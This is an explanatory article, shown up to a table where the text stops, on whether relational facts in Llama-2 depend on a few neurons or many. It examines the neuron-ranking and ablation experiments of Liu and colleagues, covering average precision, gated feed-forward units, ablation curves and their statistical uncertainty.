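# Is relational knowledge in language models held in a few neurons or spread across many?

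## What is relational knowledge, and what would it mean for it to be localised?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). During training, the model also learns facts. For example, a capable model asked where Cadillac has its headquarters answers Detroit. Relational knowledge is the part of this factual knowledge that links one thing to another, such as a company to its home city or a person to their father.

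Even a modest-sized model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and it is not obvious whether a link of this kind depends on a few of them or on many. Much of the direct evidence comes from *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) switched off neurons in two sizes of Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, and measured what the models could no longer answer. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) later re-examined the assumptions of that method. Three of its four authors had also worked on the earlier paper.

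### Triples, and three things a model may hold

Facts are often written as triples of subject, relation and object. Two running examples are (Cadillac, company_hq, Detroit) and (Ronald Reagan, person_father, Jack Reagan). The same relation can hold between different subjects and objects, so company_hq also links other companies to other cities.

A model that answers "Detroit" when prompted for Cadillac's headquarters may be relying on three different things. The first is knowledge of the relation, namely that the answer should be a city whatever the company. The second is knowledge of the entity, Cadillac, much of which may be unrelated to headquarters, such as that it makes cars and is American. The third is the single fact that links this company to this city.

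Losing a relation, an entity or a single fact would cause different errors. A model that had lost the relation company_hq would fail to give the headquarters of any company, including Cadillac, but could still name Cadillac's chief executive if it could before. A model that had lost the entity Cadillac would get both its headquarters and its chief executive wrong, but would still place other companies correctly. A model that had lost only the fact of where Cadillac is based would get just that question wrong. In practice these cases are hard to tell apart, because most experiments score only whether the answer is right. A model that gives Cadillac's headquarters as "Chicago" has kept something of the relation, since Chicago is a city, but it scores zero, as does a model that replies with gibberish.

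The distinction matters in practice for knowledge editing, the attempt to change a model's knowledge by directly altering its weights. These edits can generalise too far, and *Relation Also Knows* (2025) attributes this known fault to explanations of recall that focus mainly on the subject and neglect the relation.

The people who build a dataset partly decide what counts as one relation. Hirlimann and colleagues found no strong set of neurons for product_company, the relation between a product and its maker, which they attribute to the label covering many different kinds of links. When they narrowed the relation to cars and car companies, switching off neurons had a substantially stronger effect.

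### The dataset

Both running examples come from a dataset that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) built for *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* to test whether a simple linear map can approximate how a model handles a relation. It has 47 relations in four groups: 26 factual, 8 about common sense (the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic (the past tense of a verb) and 7 about bias (the gender that a model assumes for an occupation). The factual group supplies 9,696 of the roughly 11,000 examples. The number of examples per relation ranges from 19 for the birth years of presidents to 994 for people's mothers.

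Liu and colleagues describe the dataset as having 25 relations, which is close to the number in its factual group alone. They say they kept the 12 relations with more than 300 facts, but their list doesn't quite match that rule. They kept company_ceo, which has 298 facts in the table that Hernandez and colleagues give, and left out a person's native language, which has 919. The mismatch is probably harmless. Here are the twelve, with an example of each from the prompts of Liu and colleagues and the number of facts in the original table.

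| Relation | Example | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| company_ceo | Panasonic Corporation → Kazuhiro Tsuga | 298 |
| company_hq | Cadillac → Detroit | 674 |
| landmark_continent | Elbe → Europe | 947 |
| landmark_country | Namba Station → Japan | 836 |
| person_father | Ronald Reagan → Jack Reagan | 991 |
| person_mother | Demi Moore → Virginia King | 994 |
| person_occupation | Martin Burrell → politician | 821 |
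| person_plays_instrument | Anson Funderburgh → guitar | 513 |
| person_pro_sport | Frédéric Piquionne → soccer | 318 |
| person_sport_position | Ju Yingzhi → midfielder | 952 |
| product_company | Jeep Grand Cherokee → Chrysler | 522 |
| star_constellation | 50 Persei E → Perseus | 362 |

These relations differ in how hard they are and why. Many companies share a city, so a model that had lost its knowledge of a company but kept the relation could still sometimes answer correctly by naming a large city. Very few people share any given father, so guessing is very unlikely to work on person_father. In the constellation example, the star's name partly reveals the answer.

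Models also know some relations much better than others, which limits how much knowledge of each relation an experimenter can remove. With eight worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, named about 316 of the 674 headquarters correctly but only about 206 of the 991 fathers, according to Hernandez and colleagues.

### Inside a transformer

Llama-2, like nearly all large language models, is a transformer. For every token in the text, it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version), and passes it through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible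 next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, write what head $h$ adds to the stream at position $t$ as

$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h}\sum_j \mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)\,V_h(j).$$

Here $V_h(j)$ is what the head reads at position $j$, $\mathrm{Attn}_h(t,j)$ is the weight it gives that position, and the matrix $W_{O,h}$ maps the weighted sum back into the stream. In a question about Ronald Reagan's father, a head at the end of the prompt can thus bring in information from the token "Reagan".

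Popovič and Färber also summarise earlier work on how language models recall a fact. Information about the subject gathers at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle to late layers. Attention heads in earlier layers carry information about the relation to the position just before the answer. Attention then brings in the object from feed-forward layers at several previous positions. If this account is roughly right, information about the relation and the entity moves separately for part of the process, which is one reason to think a relation might have its own machinery.

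The feed-forward part handles each position by itself. In Llama-2 it is gated. Write $x$ for the vector that comes in from the stream. Then

$$g = W_{\text{gate}}\,x, \qquad u = W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\times u, \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,h,$$

where the multiplication goes entry by entry and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, a function that is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. The gate value therefore controls how much of the matching up value gets through. In the 7B model $g$, $u$ and $h$ each have 11,008 entries. One entry of $h$ is a hidden unit, and its size decides how much of one fixed vector, a column of the down matrix, goes into the output $y$ that the layer adds to the stream.

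Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described each hidden unit in the older, ungated version of this layer as a memory that responds to some pattern in the text (the key) and adds a vector that favours certain next words (the value). In their 16-layer model, a typical input activated hundreds of these memories in each layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual memory's top prediction.

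Papers define "neuron" differently, so "one per cent of neurons" does not always mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues count every output of the gate, up and down matrices as a neuron, which gives 26,112 per layer and 835,584 in the 7B model. Under this definition, a gate output and the matching up output are two neurons that feed the same hidden unit. Setting either to zero silences that unit, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(0)=0$, and setting both to zero has no further effect. Setting a down output to zero instead stops the layer from writing to one coordinate of the stream, no matter which hidden units contributed. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), a study of grammar, counts one neuron per hidden unit, 14,336 in each of 32 layers.

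### Ablation and the ablation curve

Ablating a neuron means overriding its value while the model runs, usually with zero or the neuron's average, and seeing what changes. The weights don't change, so the model works normally again once the override stops. A drop in performance is weak evidence on its own, since any damage might cause one, so careful studies compare it with the effect of ablating random neurons. In the grammar study, ablating 5,228 chosen neurons, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for an equal number of random neurons per layer.

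An ablation curve extends the test from one set of neurons to many nested sets. The experimenter ranks the neurons for a relation $r$, ablates the top $k$, measures the accuracy $A_r(k)$ on questions about that relation, and repeats with larger $k$. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their outputs distinguish prompts about one relation from prompts about others. They took $k$ from 10 to 50,000 and replaced each ablated neuron's value with zero. The same model can give a different curve if the neurons are ranked differently. The loss is gradual when accuracy falls in small steps, but a gradual loss does not establish how the model holds the relation.

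A relation is localised if it depends on a small set of neurons, and removing them destroys it but spares the model's other abilities. It is distributed if it depends on many neurons and cannot be selectively destroyed by removing a small set. Some relations may not fit either definition well, for example one that depends on a small set of neurons that all the model's other abilities also depend on.

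### Three questions inside one

Asking whether a relation is held in a few neurons or many mixes up three separate questions: how many neurons matter to the relation (concentration), whether they matter only to that relation (selectivity), and whether other neurons could replace them (redundancy).

Concentration can occur without selectivity. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model, out of more than 1.1 billion by the paper's count, raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 20 orders of magnitude. Masking such critical neurons in 70B-class models also made performance collapse on all seven of the study's benchmark tasks. The model presumably lost its ability to recall company_hq facts as well, so someone who tested only that relation might wrongly conclude that it was stored in those three neurons.

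A relation could be distributed across many neurons even if removing them affected no other relation. Suppose person_father depended on 40,000 neurons, each contributing a little and none of any use for other questions. Removing them all would impair only the model's answers about people's fathers.

Selectivity needs a measure of its own, and that means testing relations other than the target. Liu and colleagues use the relative drop, the fraction of the original accuracy that an ablation destroys. If $D_{r\to q}(k)$ is the relative drop on relation $q$ after ablating the top $k$ neurons for relation $r$, a simple measure of selectivity is

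$$S_r(k) = D_{r\to r}(k) - \text{the average of } D_{r\to q}(k) \text{ over the other relations } q.$$

If ablating the neurons for company_hq cut accuracy on that relation from 60% to 30% and on the others from 60% to 54%, the proportional drops would be 0.5 and 0.1, and the selectivity would be 0.4. But an average can hide large differences between relations. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), ablating a circuit (a set of cooperating components) selected for the relation between countries and capitals cut accuracy on star constellations from 85.6% to 41.7%, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three. Accuracy on the countries of landmarks, which seems a much more closely related task, fell only from 90.0% to 88.0%. Researchers name a circuit after the relation they used to find it, so the name is a poor guide to what else the circuit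 does.

One can also measure concentration and sharing separately on the same neurons. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) scored 353,280 neurons for their part in changing a model's answer when the prompt contains a negation. The top 1% held 39.7% of the total positive score, which is fairly concentrated. But the 256 highest-scoring neurons for a given relation overlapped with the 256 highest overall by only 21.5% on average, so which neurons scored highest depended a lot on the relation.

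Redundancy can hide a localised relation from a test that removes too few neurons. Suppose two groups of ten neurons can each supply what company_hq needs, and neither group does anything else. Ablating either group alone leaves accuracy unchanged, so each looks irrelevant, but ablating both removes the relation. The relation is still localised, because it depends on only twenty of 835,584 neurons and ablating them damages nothing else. Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one during the same run, can also leave accuracy unchanged, even if no spare group was active before the ablation.

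## How are the neurons tied to a relation found?

An ablation curve depends on how the neurons are ranked. A poor ranking can make a relation look more spread out than it is, because some of the neurons that matter are ranked too low. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by a statistical score that Cuadros and colleagues had proposed in 2022 and Kojima and colleagues had since used to find neurons tied to particular languages.

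### From prompts to a ranked list

The procedure starts with the facts of one relation, such as company_hq. Liu and colleagues randomly set aside 50 facts for later testing and turned the rest into short prompts with no worked examples, such as "The headquarters of Cadillac are in the city of? Answer:". They kept a prompt only if the two tokens the model generated matched the first two tokens of the correct answer. The idea is that neurons that help the model use a relation should be active when it answers correctly. This test is lenient for a long name like Kazuhiro Tsuga, since the model can probably pass by getting only the beginning right. The filter also leaves fewer prompts for relations the model often gets wrong, and it means that the rankings for the 7B and 13B models are based on somewhat different sets of prompts.

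The remaining prompts are the positive examples. For negative examples, Liu and colleagues drew four times as many prompts at random from the other relations. The ranking for company_hq therefore compares prompts about headquarters with prompts about fathers, instruments, constellations and so on.

Each prompt then goes through the model, and every neuron produces one value per token. If $o_{m,j,n}$ is the output of neuron $m$ at token $n$ of prompt $j$, and the prompt has $T_j$ tokens, the neuron's value for the whole prompt is the average

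$$\bar o_{m,j} = \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{n=1}^{T_j} o_{m,j,n}.$$

Averaging over tokens is convenient, but it discards the position at which the neuron was active. In a ten-token prompt, a neuron with the value 6 at one token and zero at the others has an average of 0.6, the same as a neuron with the value 0.6 at every token. The average gives no extra weight to activity at the last token, where the model is about to name the city. Positive and negative values at different tokens can also cancel out.

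The next step asks how well this one number separates the positive prompts from the negative ones. Sort all the prompts by the neuron's value, highest first, and go down the list. At each positive example, work out what fraction of the prompts so far are positive (the precision). The mean of these fractions is the average precision, or AP. With $P$ positive examples, the $i$-th of which sits at position $\rho_i$ in the list,

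$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{\rho_i}.$$

Suppose a neuron's values are 0.9 and 0.4 on two positive prompts and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on three negative ones.

| Position | Value | Prompt | Precision at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | positive | 1/1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | negative | |
| 3 | 0.4 | positive | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | negative | |
| 5 | 0.1 | negative | |

The AP is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. A neuron with every positive prompt ranked above every negative one would score 1. With so few prompts, 0.83 isn't very impressive, since a random order of these five would score 0.59 on average. With hundreds of prompts, luck matters much less, and the average score for a random order is close to the share of positives, which is 0.2 when there are four negatives for each positive.

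Finally, Liu and colleagues sorted all the neurons by AP and called the top $k$ relation-specific. In their main experiments $k$ is 3,000, about 0.36% of the candidates in the 7B model and 0.23% in the 13B model. Most of these neurons are in the middle layers, except those for person_mother in the 13B model. Using the same cut-off for every relation is a simplification, since Hirlimann and colleagues found that the number of relevant neurons varies by relation.

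### What the score leaves out

A neuron gets a high AP only if its values tend to be higher on the relation's prompts than on other prompts. A neuron whose value was lower on every company_hq prompt than on any other prompt would separate the two groups perfectly. But with 100 positives and 400 negatives, its AP would be about 0.11, well below chance, and it would rank near the bottom of the list. The instructions that Liu and colleagues released with their code select the "top" group of neurons, so they leave out neurons like this one.

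Leaving out neurons with low outputs for a relation matters more when those outputs are strongly negative than when they are near zero. If a neuron's output is already near zero for the relation, setting it to zero would change little, so leaving it out doesn't harm an ablation experiment, though the experiment can't show whether the near-zero output was important. But many of the outputs that the method ranks can also be strongly negative. A neuron that outputs −5 for company_hq and near zero for everything else gets the same low score, and zeroing it could change a good deal.

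The AP also doesn't depend on the size of a neuron's values. Dividing them all by a thousand leaves the prompts in the same order, so the AP stays the same. A neuron that contributes almost nothing to the model's computation can therefore rank above one that contributes a great deal but is slightly less consistent.

Both problems arise because AP measures association, not effect. It shows that a neuron's output tends to be higher when the prompt is about headquarters. The neuron may help the model retrieve a city, or it may only respond to the word "headquarters" in the template. The ablation that follows does test for an effect, but on all 3,000 neurons at once. If accuracy falls, some of them matter, but the rest may have no effect.

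### What counts as one neuron

The method ranks gate, up and down outputs together, 835,584 in the 7B model and 1,310,720 in the 13B model. Each of the 13B model's 40 layers is wider than those in the 7B model, with 13,824 gate outputs, 13,824 up outputs and 5,120 down outputs.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting neurons in gated models, counts one neuron per hidden unit. The 7B model would have 352,256 neurons by that count. The figure of 835,584 comes from counting each hidden unit twice and adding 131,072 down-projection outputs, which are not hidden units.

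The double counting has a consequence for ablation. Zeroing either the gate output $g_i$ or the up output $u_i$ silences hidden unit $i$, because its value $h_i$ is the product of $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)$ and $u_i$. The rest of the model receives the two outputs only through that product, so zeroing one is the same intervention as zeroing the other. (This holds only for zero. If the experimenter replaced $g_i$ or $u_i$ with its average, the two results would usually differ.)

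Silencing a list of 3,000 "neurons" might therefore switch off 3,000 hidden units, or only 1,500 if the list consisted entirely of pairs of gate and up outputs from the same units. A random draw of 3,000 from the 7B model would contain only four or five such pairs on average. A ranked list could easily contain more, because a unit whose gate output responds to a relation may well have an up output that does too. So the neuron count on the horizontal axis of an ablation curve is only a rough guide to how much of the model the experimenter has switched off.

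Liu and colleagues also ranked different kinds of outputs separately in the 7B model, zeroing the top 3,000 each time. The counts by type below follow from the model's dimensions.

| Outputs ranked | Candidates | Effect on the target relation |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, up and down | 835,584 | Clearest drop in accuracy |
| Gate only | 352,256 | Similar, but less marked |
| Up only | 352,256 | Little effect in general |
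| Down only | 131,072 | No consistent drop |
| Attention only | 524,288 | No consistent drop |
| All of the above | 1,359,872 | Similar to the first row, but less marked |

They concluded that it makes no sense to consider up outputs alone. But the difference between the two rows in the ablation result must come from which units each ranking selects, not from gate outputs carrying relational knowledge that up outputs lack. Algebraically, zeroing the up outputs of the 3,000 units in the gate-only set would do exactly the same damage as zeroing their gate outputs. This assumes that the program overrides the matrix outputs themselves, as both the paper and the released instructions describe.

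One plausible reason that gate outputs pick out more useful units is that a high up value has little effect when the gate is closed. Suppose a unit's up value is 3 on every company_hq prompt and lower on all others, which gives its up output an AP of 1. If its gate value on the company_hq prompts is −6, then $\mathrm{SiLU}(-6)\approx-0.015$ and $h_i\approx-0.04$, so the unit writes almost nothing and zeroing it has little effect. With a gate value of 4, $h_i$ would be about 11.8. A high gate value is a better sign that the unit is in use, although the up value could still be close to zero.

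The sign of the up value can also make the rankings disagree. Suppose a unit has a gate value of 3 and an up value of −2 on company_hq prompts, and values of −3 and 1 on all others. Its hidden value is about −5.7 on company_hq prompts and −0.14 on the rest, so it clearly responds differently to the relation. The unit gets a perfect AP of 1 when ranked by gate output but comes near the bottom when ranked by up output or hidden value, even though zeroing any of the three has the same effect.

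Units of this kind exist. Gerstner and Schütze examined one in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with the same kind of gated layer. In 67.7% of its activations, the gate value was positive and the up value was negative, although they had expected from its weights that the two would have the same sign most of the time. Both values were negative in only 17.34% of activations, but these included the most interpretable ones, which occurred on text where the next word was or could well be "again". Averaging over the tokens of a prompt would blend these cases.

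Hirlimann and colleagues report that results depend on which internal signal is used to identify neurons. The comparison of gate and up outputs, two signals from the same units, fits that finding. It is a little harder to explain why the joint ranking of gate, up and down outputs in the table did more damage than gate outputs alone, since it can't silence more hidden units and may well silence fewer. All of its gate outputs are also in the gate-only set, so any extra damage must come from the up and down outputs that make up the rest of the joint set. Either a few of those matter a lot, perhaps in combination with the gate outputs, or the difference is partly noise. With 50 held-out questions per relation, a single answer changes accuracy by two percentage points.

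### Ranking by influence on the answer

An alternative is to rank hidden units by how much they write. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, do this for models whose feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, of which only a few process any given token. They score unit $i$ as

$$I_i = \lVert w_i\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t \bigl(p(t)\,h_i(t)\bigr)^2},$$

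where $w_i$ is the column of the down matrix that the unit writes, $h_i(t)$ is its value at token $t$, and $p(t)$ is the weight that the model gives to the unit's expert. In a model like Llama-2 there are no experts and $p(t)$ would simply be 1. This score is high for strongly negative values as well as positive ones, and low for units that write next to nothing. But it doesn't compare one kind of text with another, so a unit that is busy on all text would score high for every relation.

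Gradient attribution goes a step further and asks how the unit's value affects a particular answer. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the model gives to "Detroit" when we set hidden unit $i$ to the value $a$, and let $h$ be the value it really takes. One common version, integrated gradients, adds up the slope of $P$ as the unit's value rises from zero to $h$:

$$h\int_0^1 P'(\alpha h)\,d\alpha = P(h)-P(0).$$

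The right-hand side is how much the probability of "Detroit" would fall if we zeroed only this unit. So for a single unit, the attribution equals the causal effect of ablating it. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so a popular shortcut is to take the slope only once, at the unit's real value, and use $h\,P'(h)$ as the estimate. One forward and one backward pass then give estimates for every unit at once. The estimate can be badly wrong where $P$ is curved. If the model is already almost certain of "Detroit", the slope at $h$ may be close to zero even though removing the unit would lower the probability.

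Studies of knowledge neurons use attribution to score how much units contribute to single facts, which suits the method because its formula requires a particular answer. A unit that promotes the word "Detroit" will score well on Cadillac's headquarters even if it has nothing to do with headquarters in general. To find units for the relation, one would average the attributions over many companies in many cities, which greatly lowers the scores of units that favour one city.

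The most direct method is to ablate each unit separately and rank the units by how much this harms the model's performance. In their review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues describe such causal methods alongside statistical methods, like their own, and probing methods, which train a small classifier on the neurons' values. But ablating each of the 352,256 hidden units in Llama-2-7B on 300 prompts would take more than 100 million runs of the model.

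Causal ranking also has trouble with redundancy. If either of two groups of units is enough for the job, every unit in both gets a score of about zero. AP would rank both groups highly as long as both were more active for the relation. A causal ranking on company_hq alone would also put units that the model needs for everything at the top of the list. AP already compares the relation with others, but a causal method has to add that comparison, for instance by subtracting the average damage to other relations.

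AP ranks neurons by how selectively they respond, and single-unit ablation ranks them by how much they affect the model's output. A neuron can rank high on one measure and low on the other, so neither ranking is simply better. A reasonable compromise would be to use AP or a gradient estimate to make a long list of candidates, then test them by ablation in smaller groups.

### Would other prompts give the same neurons?

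If a ranking reflects how the model handles a relation, it shouldn't change much when the prompts change. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues redrew the negative examples with different random seeds and report that the neurons for each relation changed little, but they give no figure. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the positive prompts stayed the same and the new negatives came from the same 11 relations, with the same wording.

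The wording of the positive prompts varies very little. In the English templates that Liu and colleagues list, seven of the twelve relations have only one phrasing. The other five have two, but the two printed for company_hq are identical. Every prompt also ends with a question mark and the word "Answer:". It is therefore unclear whether the top 3,000 neurons for company_hq would remain in the list if the prompt were "Cadillac is based in".

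Some evidence comes from a different setting. Zhou and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions and free generation tasks in the same subject areas, and selected the highest-scoring neurons for each by the size measure above. They split each set of 128 documents in half and compared the neurons selected from each half. Over six models and four sizes of neuron set, the overlap averaged 67% for multiple-choice text and 61% for generation. Between the two formats, it averaged only 35%. That is still far more than the 6% or so expected for random sets of these sizes, so changing the format altered much of the set but far from all of it.

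This result doesn't transfer directly to relations. The sets stand for broad areas such as mathematics or medicine, the models have a different design, and the ranking depends on size rather than AP. Switching from multiple choice to free generation is also a much bigger change than rephrasing a question, and some of the difference may come from the content of the texts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a list of neurons found with one template is tied to the relation rather than to the template.

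*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) concerns neurons selected by a sparse probe, which is a classifier that may use only a few neurons. It proposes some checks that take little compute and could be run on any list of neurons tied to a relation. One check repeats the selection on at least five random resamples of the training data and measures how far the resulting sets agree, using the Jaccard similarity (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). An average below 0.7 is a warning that the selection depends too much on the particular examples. Another check repeats the selection on different datasets, with a similarity near zero as the warning sign.

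A third check tests whether any selected neurons correlate strongly (above 0.7 in absolute value) with neurons outside the set. A sparse probe may keep one of two near-identical neurons and drop the other almost arbitrarily, so its selection is unstable. AP scores each neuron separately, so both would rank high. The resulting list is more stable but also more repetitive, since many of its neurons may carry much the same information.

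To reach the Jaccard threshold of 0.7, two sets of equal size must share about 82% of their members, since sets that share a fraction $o$ have a similarity of $o/(2-o)$. The overlaps of 67% and 61% that Zhou and colleagues found within a single format correspond to roughly 0.51 and 0.44, and the 35% between formats to 0.21. One would expect lower agreement from their test, however, because their halves had no documents in common, while random resamples of the same data share many examples.

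## What happens to a relation as its neurons are removed?

Liu and colleagues tested each ranking on the 50 facts per relation they had set aside. They zeroed the top 3,000 neurons for a relation, asked the model each question, and scored its answers with the same two-token match they had used to filter the ranking prompts. They compared these scores with those of the intact model and of a model with 3,000 random neurons zeroed, averaged over ten random draws. The results are from the first version of their paper, released in February 2025. A revised version appeared that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

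### Removing 3,000 neurons at once

Zeroing random neurons made little difference to accuracy. Zeroing the ranked neurons clearly lowered it for most relations in both models, though only moderately for some, such as product_company. Accuracy fell to zero only for landmark_country in the 13B model.

The drop appeared both on the prompts used to rank the neurons and on the held-out questions. The held-out result is more informative because the ranking prompts had been filtered to those the intact model answers correctly, so any change on them can only lower the score. The held-out questions also have different subjects. None of the companies in the company_hq test had appeared in the ranking prompts for that relation, so neurons that respond to particular companies can't explain the drop. Liu and colleagues conclude that some neurons concern the relation itself, regardless of the entities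 involved.

That conclusion is better supported for subjects than for objects. They write that the two sets of prompts share no entities, but their procedure only guarantees that the sets share no subjects. The 947 facts for landmark_continent have at most seven different answers, so almost every answer in the held-out set must also occur in the ranking prompts. A neuron that promotes the word "Europe" could rank high for this relation, and zeroing it would then lower accuracy on landmarks that were not in the ranking prompts. The problem is much smaller for person_father, where answers rarely repeat.

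The random baseline rules out the simplest alternative, that zeroing any 3,000 neurons would do the same, but it isn't an especially demanding control. Most of the ranked neurons are in the middle layers, while a random draw spreads over all the layers, so a draw that matched the ranked set layer by layer would be a fairer comparison. If much of the damage came from a handful of neurons that the model needs for everything, random draws would also probably miss them, because a given neuron in the 7B model has only about a 3.5% chance of appearing in at least one of ten draws.

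The one relation that fell to zero was landmark_country. With the same 3,000 neurons zeroed, the 13B model failed completely on it in English but not in German, so it had kept at least some of these facts even though it could no longer produce them in reply to the English prompt. For many other relations, however, zeroing neurons found with English prompts did lower accuracy in other languages. The scoring may also exaggerate some losses. A damaged model that began its reply with "It is in" would get no credit, even if the next word was the right country.

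### From 10 neurons to 50,000

Liu and colleagues then varied how many neurons they zeroed for each relation, testing 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000. In the 7B model, most relations had lost much of their accuracy by 3,000 or 10,000 neurons, which is also roughly where accuracy began to fall on relations other than the targeted one.

Some relations were far more sensitive. Zeroing just 50 neurons, 0.006% of the candidates, cut accuracy on star_constellation from 80% to 50%, and person_plays_instrument showed a similar decline. At the other extreme, zeroing 50,000 neurons, 6% of the candidates, still left accuracy on person_occupation at about 20%. Those 50,000 could represent up to 14% of the hidden units, depending on how many of the zeroed outputs belong to the same unit.

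The two running examples, company_hq and person_father, fall between these extremes. When the number of zeroed neurons rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the 7B model lost 5 of the 50 company_hq facts and 6 of the 50 person_father facts. Accuracy therefore fell by 10 and 12 percentage points, or by less if some wrong answers became right. With 50,000 neurons zeroed, accuracy on both relations was probably at or near zero, since Liu and colleagues name only person_occupation and product_company as exceptions. The company_hq result is hard to interpret, though, because by then the model was also failing on every other relation.

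With only 50 questions per relation, these figures are imprecise. The standard error of an accuracy of 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}}\approx 0.07,$$

or 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 36% to 64%. Comparing two points on the same curve is a little different, because the questions are the same both times. If $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the accuracy falls by $(b-c)/50$, with a standard error of

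$$\frac{1}{50}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{50}}.$$

Accuracy on star_constellation falls from 80% to 50%, a net loss of 15 correct answers. If no wrong answers became right, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the 30-point fall is far too large to be explained by which stars happened to be in the test. Accuracy on company_hq falls by 10 points, or five facts, between 1,000 and 3,000 removed neurons. The standard error is about 4 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 18 points. Small rises and falls in these curves are probably due to chance.

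### Why relations differ so much

Liu and colleagues suggest that a relation with fewer distinct objects may depend on fewer critical neurons. That could fit constellations and instruments, but landmark_continent has fewer possible answers than either, and they don't mention it among the sensitive relations. The star_constellation relation may also be sensitive because a name like "50 Persei E" nearly contains the answer. The model may need little more than a way to turn "Persei" into "Perseus", and removing fifty neurons might disrupt that step without affecting much knowledge of the stars.

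The ranking method may explain part of the slow decline of person_occupation. Three of the other eleven relations concern the instrument a person plays, the sport they play and their position in it, which are all close to occupation. A neuron that helps with all four relations would be active on many of the negative examples and would get a lower score. The model might then keep answering because many of the neurons that matter for occupations are not near the top of the list. None of the twelve relations is similarly close to the constellation relation, so its neurons are easier to identify with this ranking.

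In the 13B model, accuracy again fell as more neurons were zeroed, but for person_occupation and product_company it barely fell over part of the range. Liu and colleagues think the model may have memorised the facts in these two relations especially well. The difference from the 7B model may also come partly from the size of the ablation, because 50,000 neurons are 6% of the candidates in the 7B model but only 3.8% in the 13B model.

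The broad label that Hirlimann and colleagues point to could also explain why product_company holds up so well, and their narrower relation between cars and car companies favours this explanation over strong memorisation. If the facts were simply well memorised, narrowing the relation should have made little difference, but it made the relation easier to damage. Strong memorisation could still play some part, but it isn't needed to explain why product_company holds up. It is unclear whether person_occupation would split up in the same way.

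Hirlimann and colleagues reported at a workshop in July 2026 that the number of relevant neurons varies from relation to relation, which makes results at a fixed 3,000 neurons hard to compare. If a relation depends on only a few hundred neurons, zeroing the rest of the 3,000 may only harm other abilities. If it depends on 8,000, the test understates how much the model relies on them. A fairer comparison would count the neurons that must be zeroed to cause a fixed drop in accuracy, such as a halving. In the 7B model, halving accuracy takes somewhat more than 50 neurons for star_constellation and could take thousands or tens of thousands for person_occupation. The count would still depend on the quality of the ranking, since a poor ranking puts irrelevant neurons ahead of relevant ones.

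Relations also differ in how widely their signal spreads across attention heads. Popovič and Färber trained classifiers to recognise relations and found that the classifiers' accuracy correlated with how distributed the signal was.

No one seems to have replicated these curves on models newer than Llama-2. More recent work on individual neurons has a different aim. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses ordinary neurons to repeat an earlier case study that used cross-layer transcoders, which are separately trained components that stand in for feed-forward layers and break their work into more interpretable parts. The results were analogous. This is some reason to think that neurons are still useful units to study, but it doesn't show how many of them a relation such as company_hq depends on.

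### Do the neurons work together?

Liu and colleagues call the downward trend "neuron cumulativity". In the February 2025 version of their paper, the term means that zeroing more of a relation's neurons makes the model lose more of that relation's facts. In the version published at EMNLP, they redefined it to mean that many neurons contribute jointly to processing a relation's facts, and that no single neuron fully encodes any of those facts.

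The first definition describes a curve, which isn't enough to establish the second definition's claim about how the model works. Suppose every company_hq fact depended on a single neuron of its own, and these neurons were scattered through the ranking. Zeroing more neurons would then make the model lose more facts, as the first definition requires, but no two neurons would contribute jointly to any fact. The February version leaned towards a picture like this, since it described the neurons as associated with different facts of the relation.

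Another experiment in that version helps decide between the two explanations. Liu and colleagues took the held-out facts that the 7B model still got right without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. They then restored the top 1,000 and zeroed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000. If each fact depended on its own neurons, the neurons for these facts would have to be among those 2,000, and the model should fail on all of these facts again.

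| Relation | Facts lost between 1,000 and 3,000 neurons | Of these, lost when only the extra 2,000 are zeroed | Of these, still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| person_sport_position | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| star_constellation | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| company_ceo | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| product_company | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| person_pro_sport | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| person_occupation | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| person_mother | 7 | 5 | 2 |
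| person_father | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| landmark_country | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| landmark_continent | 6 | 2 | 4 |
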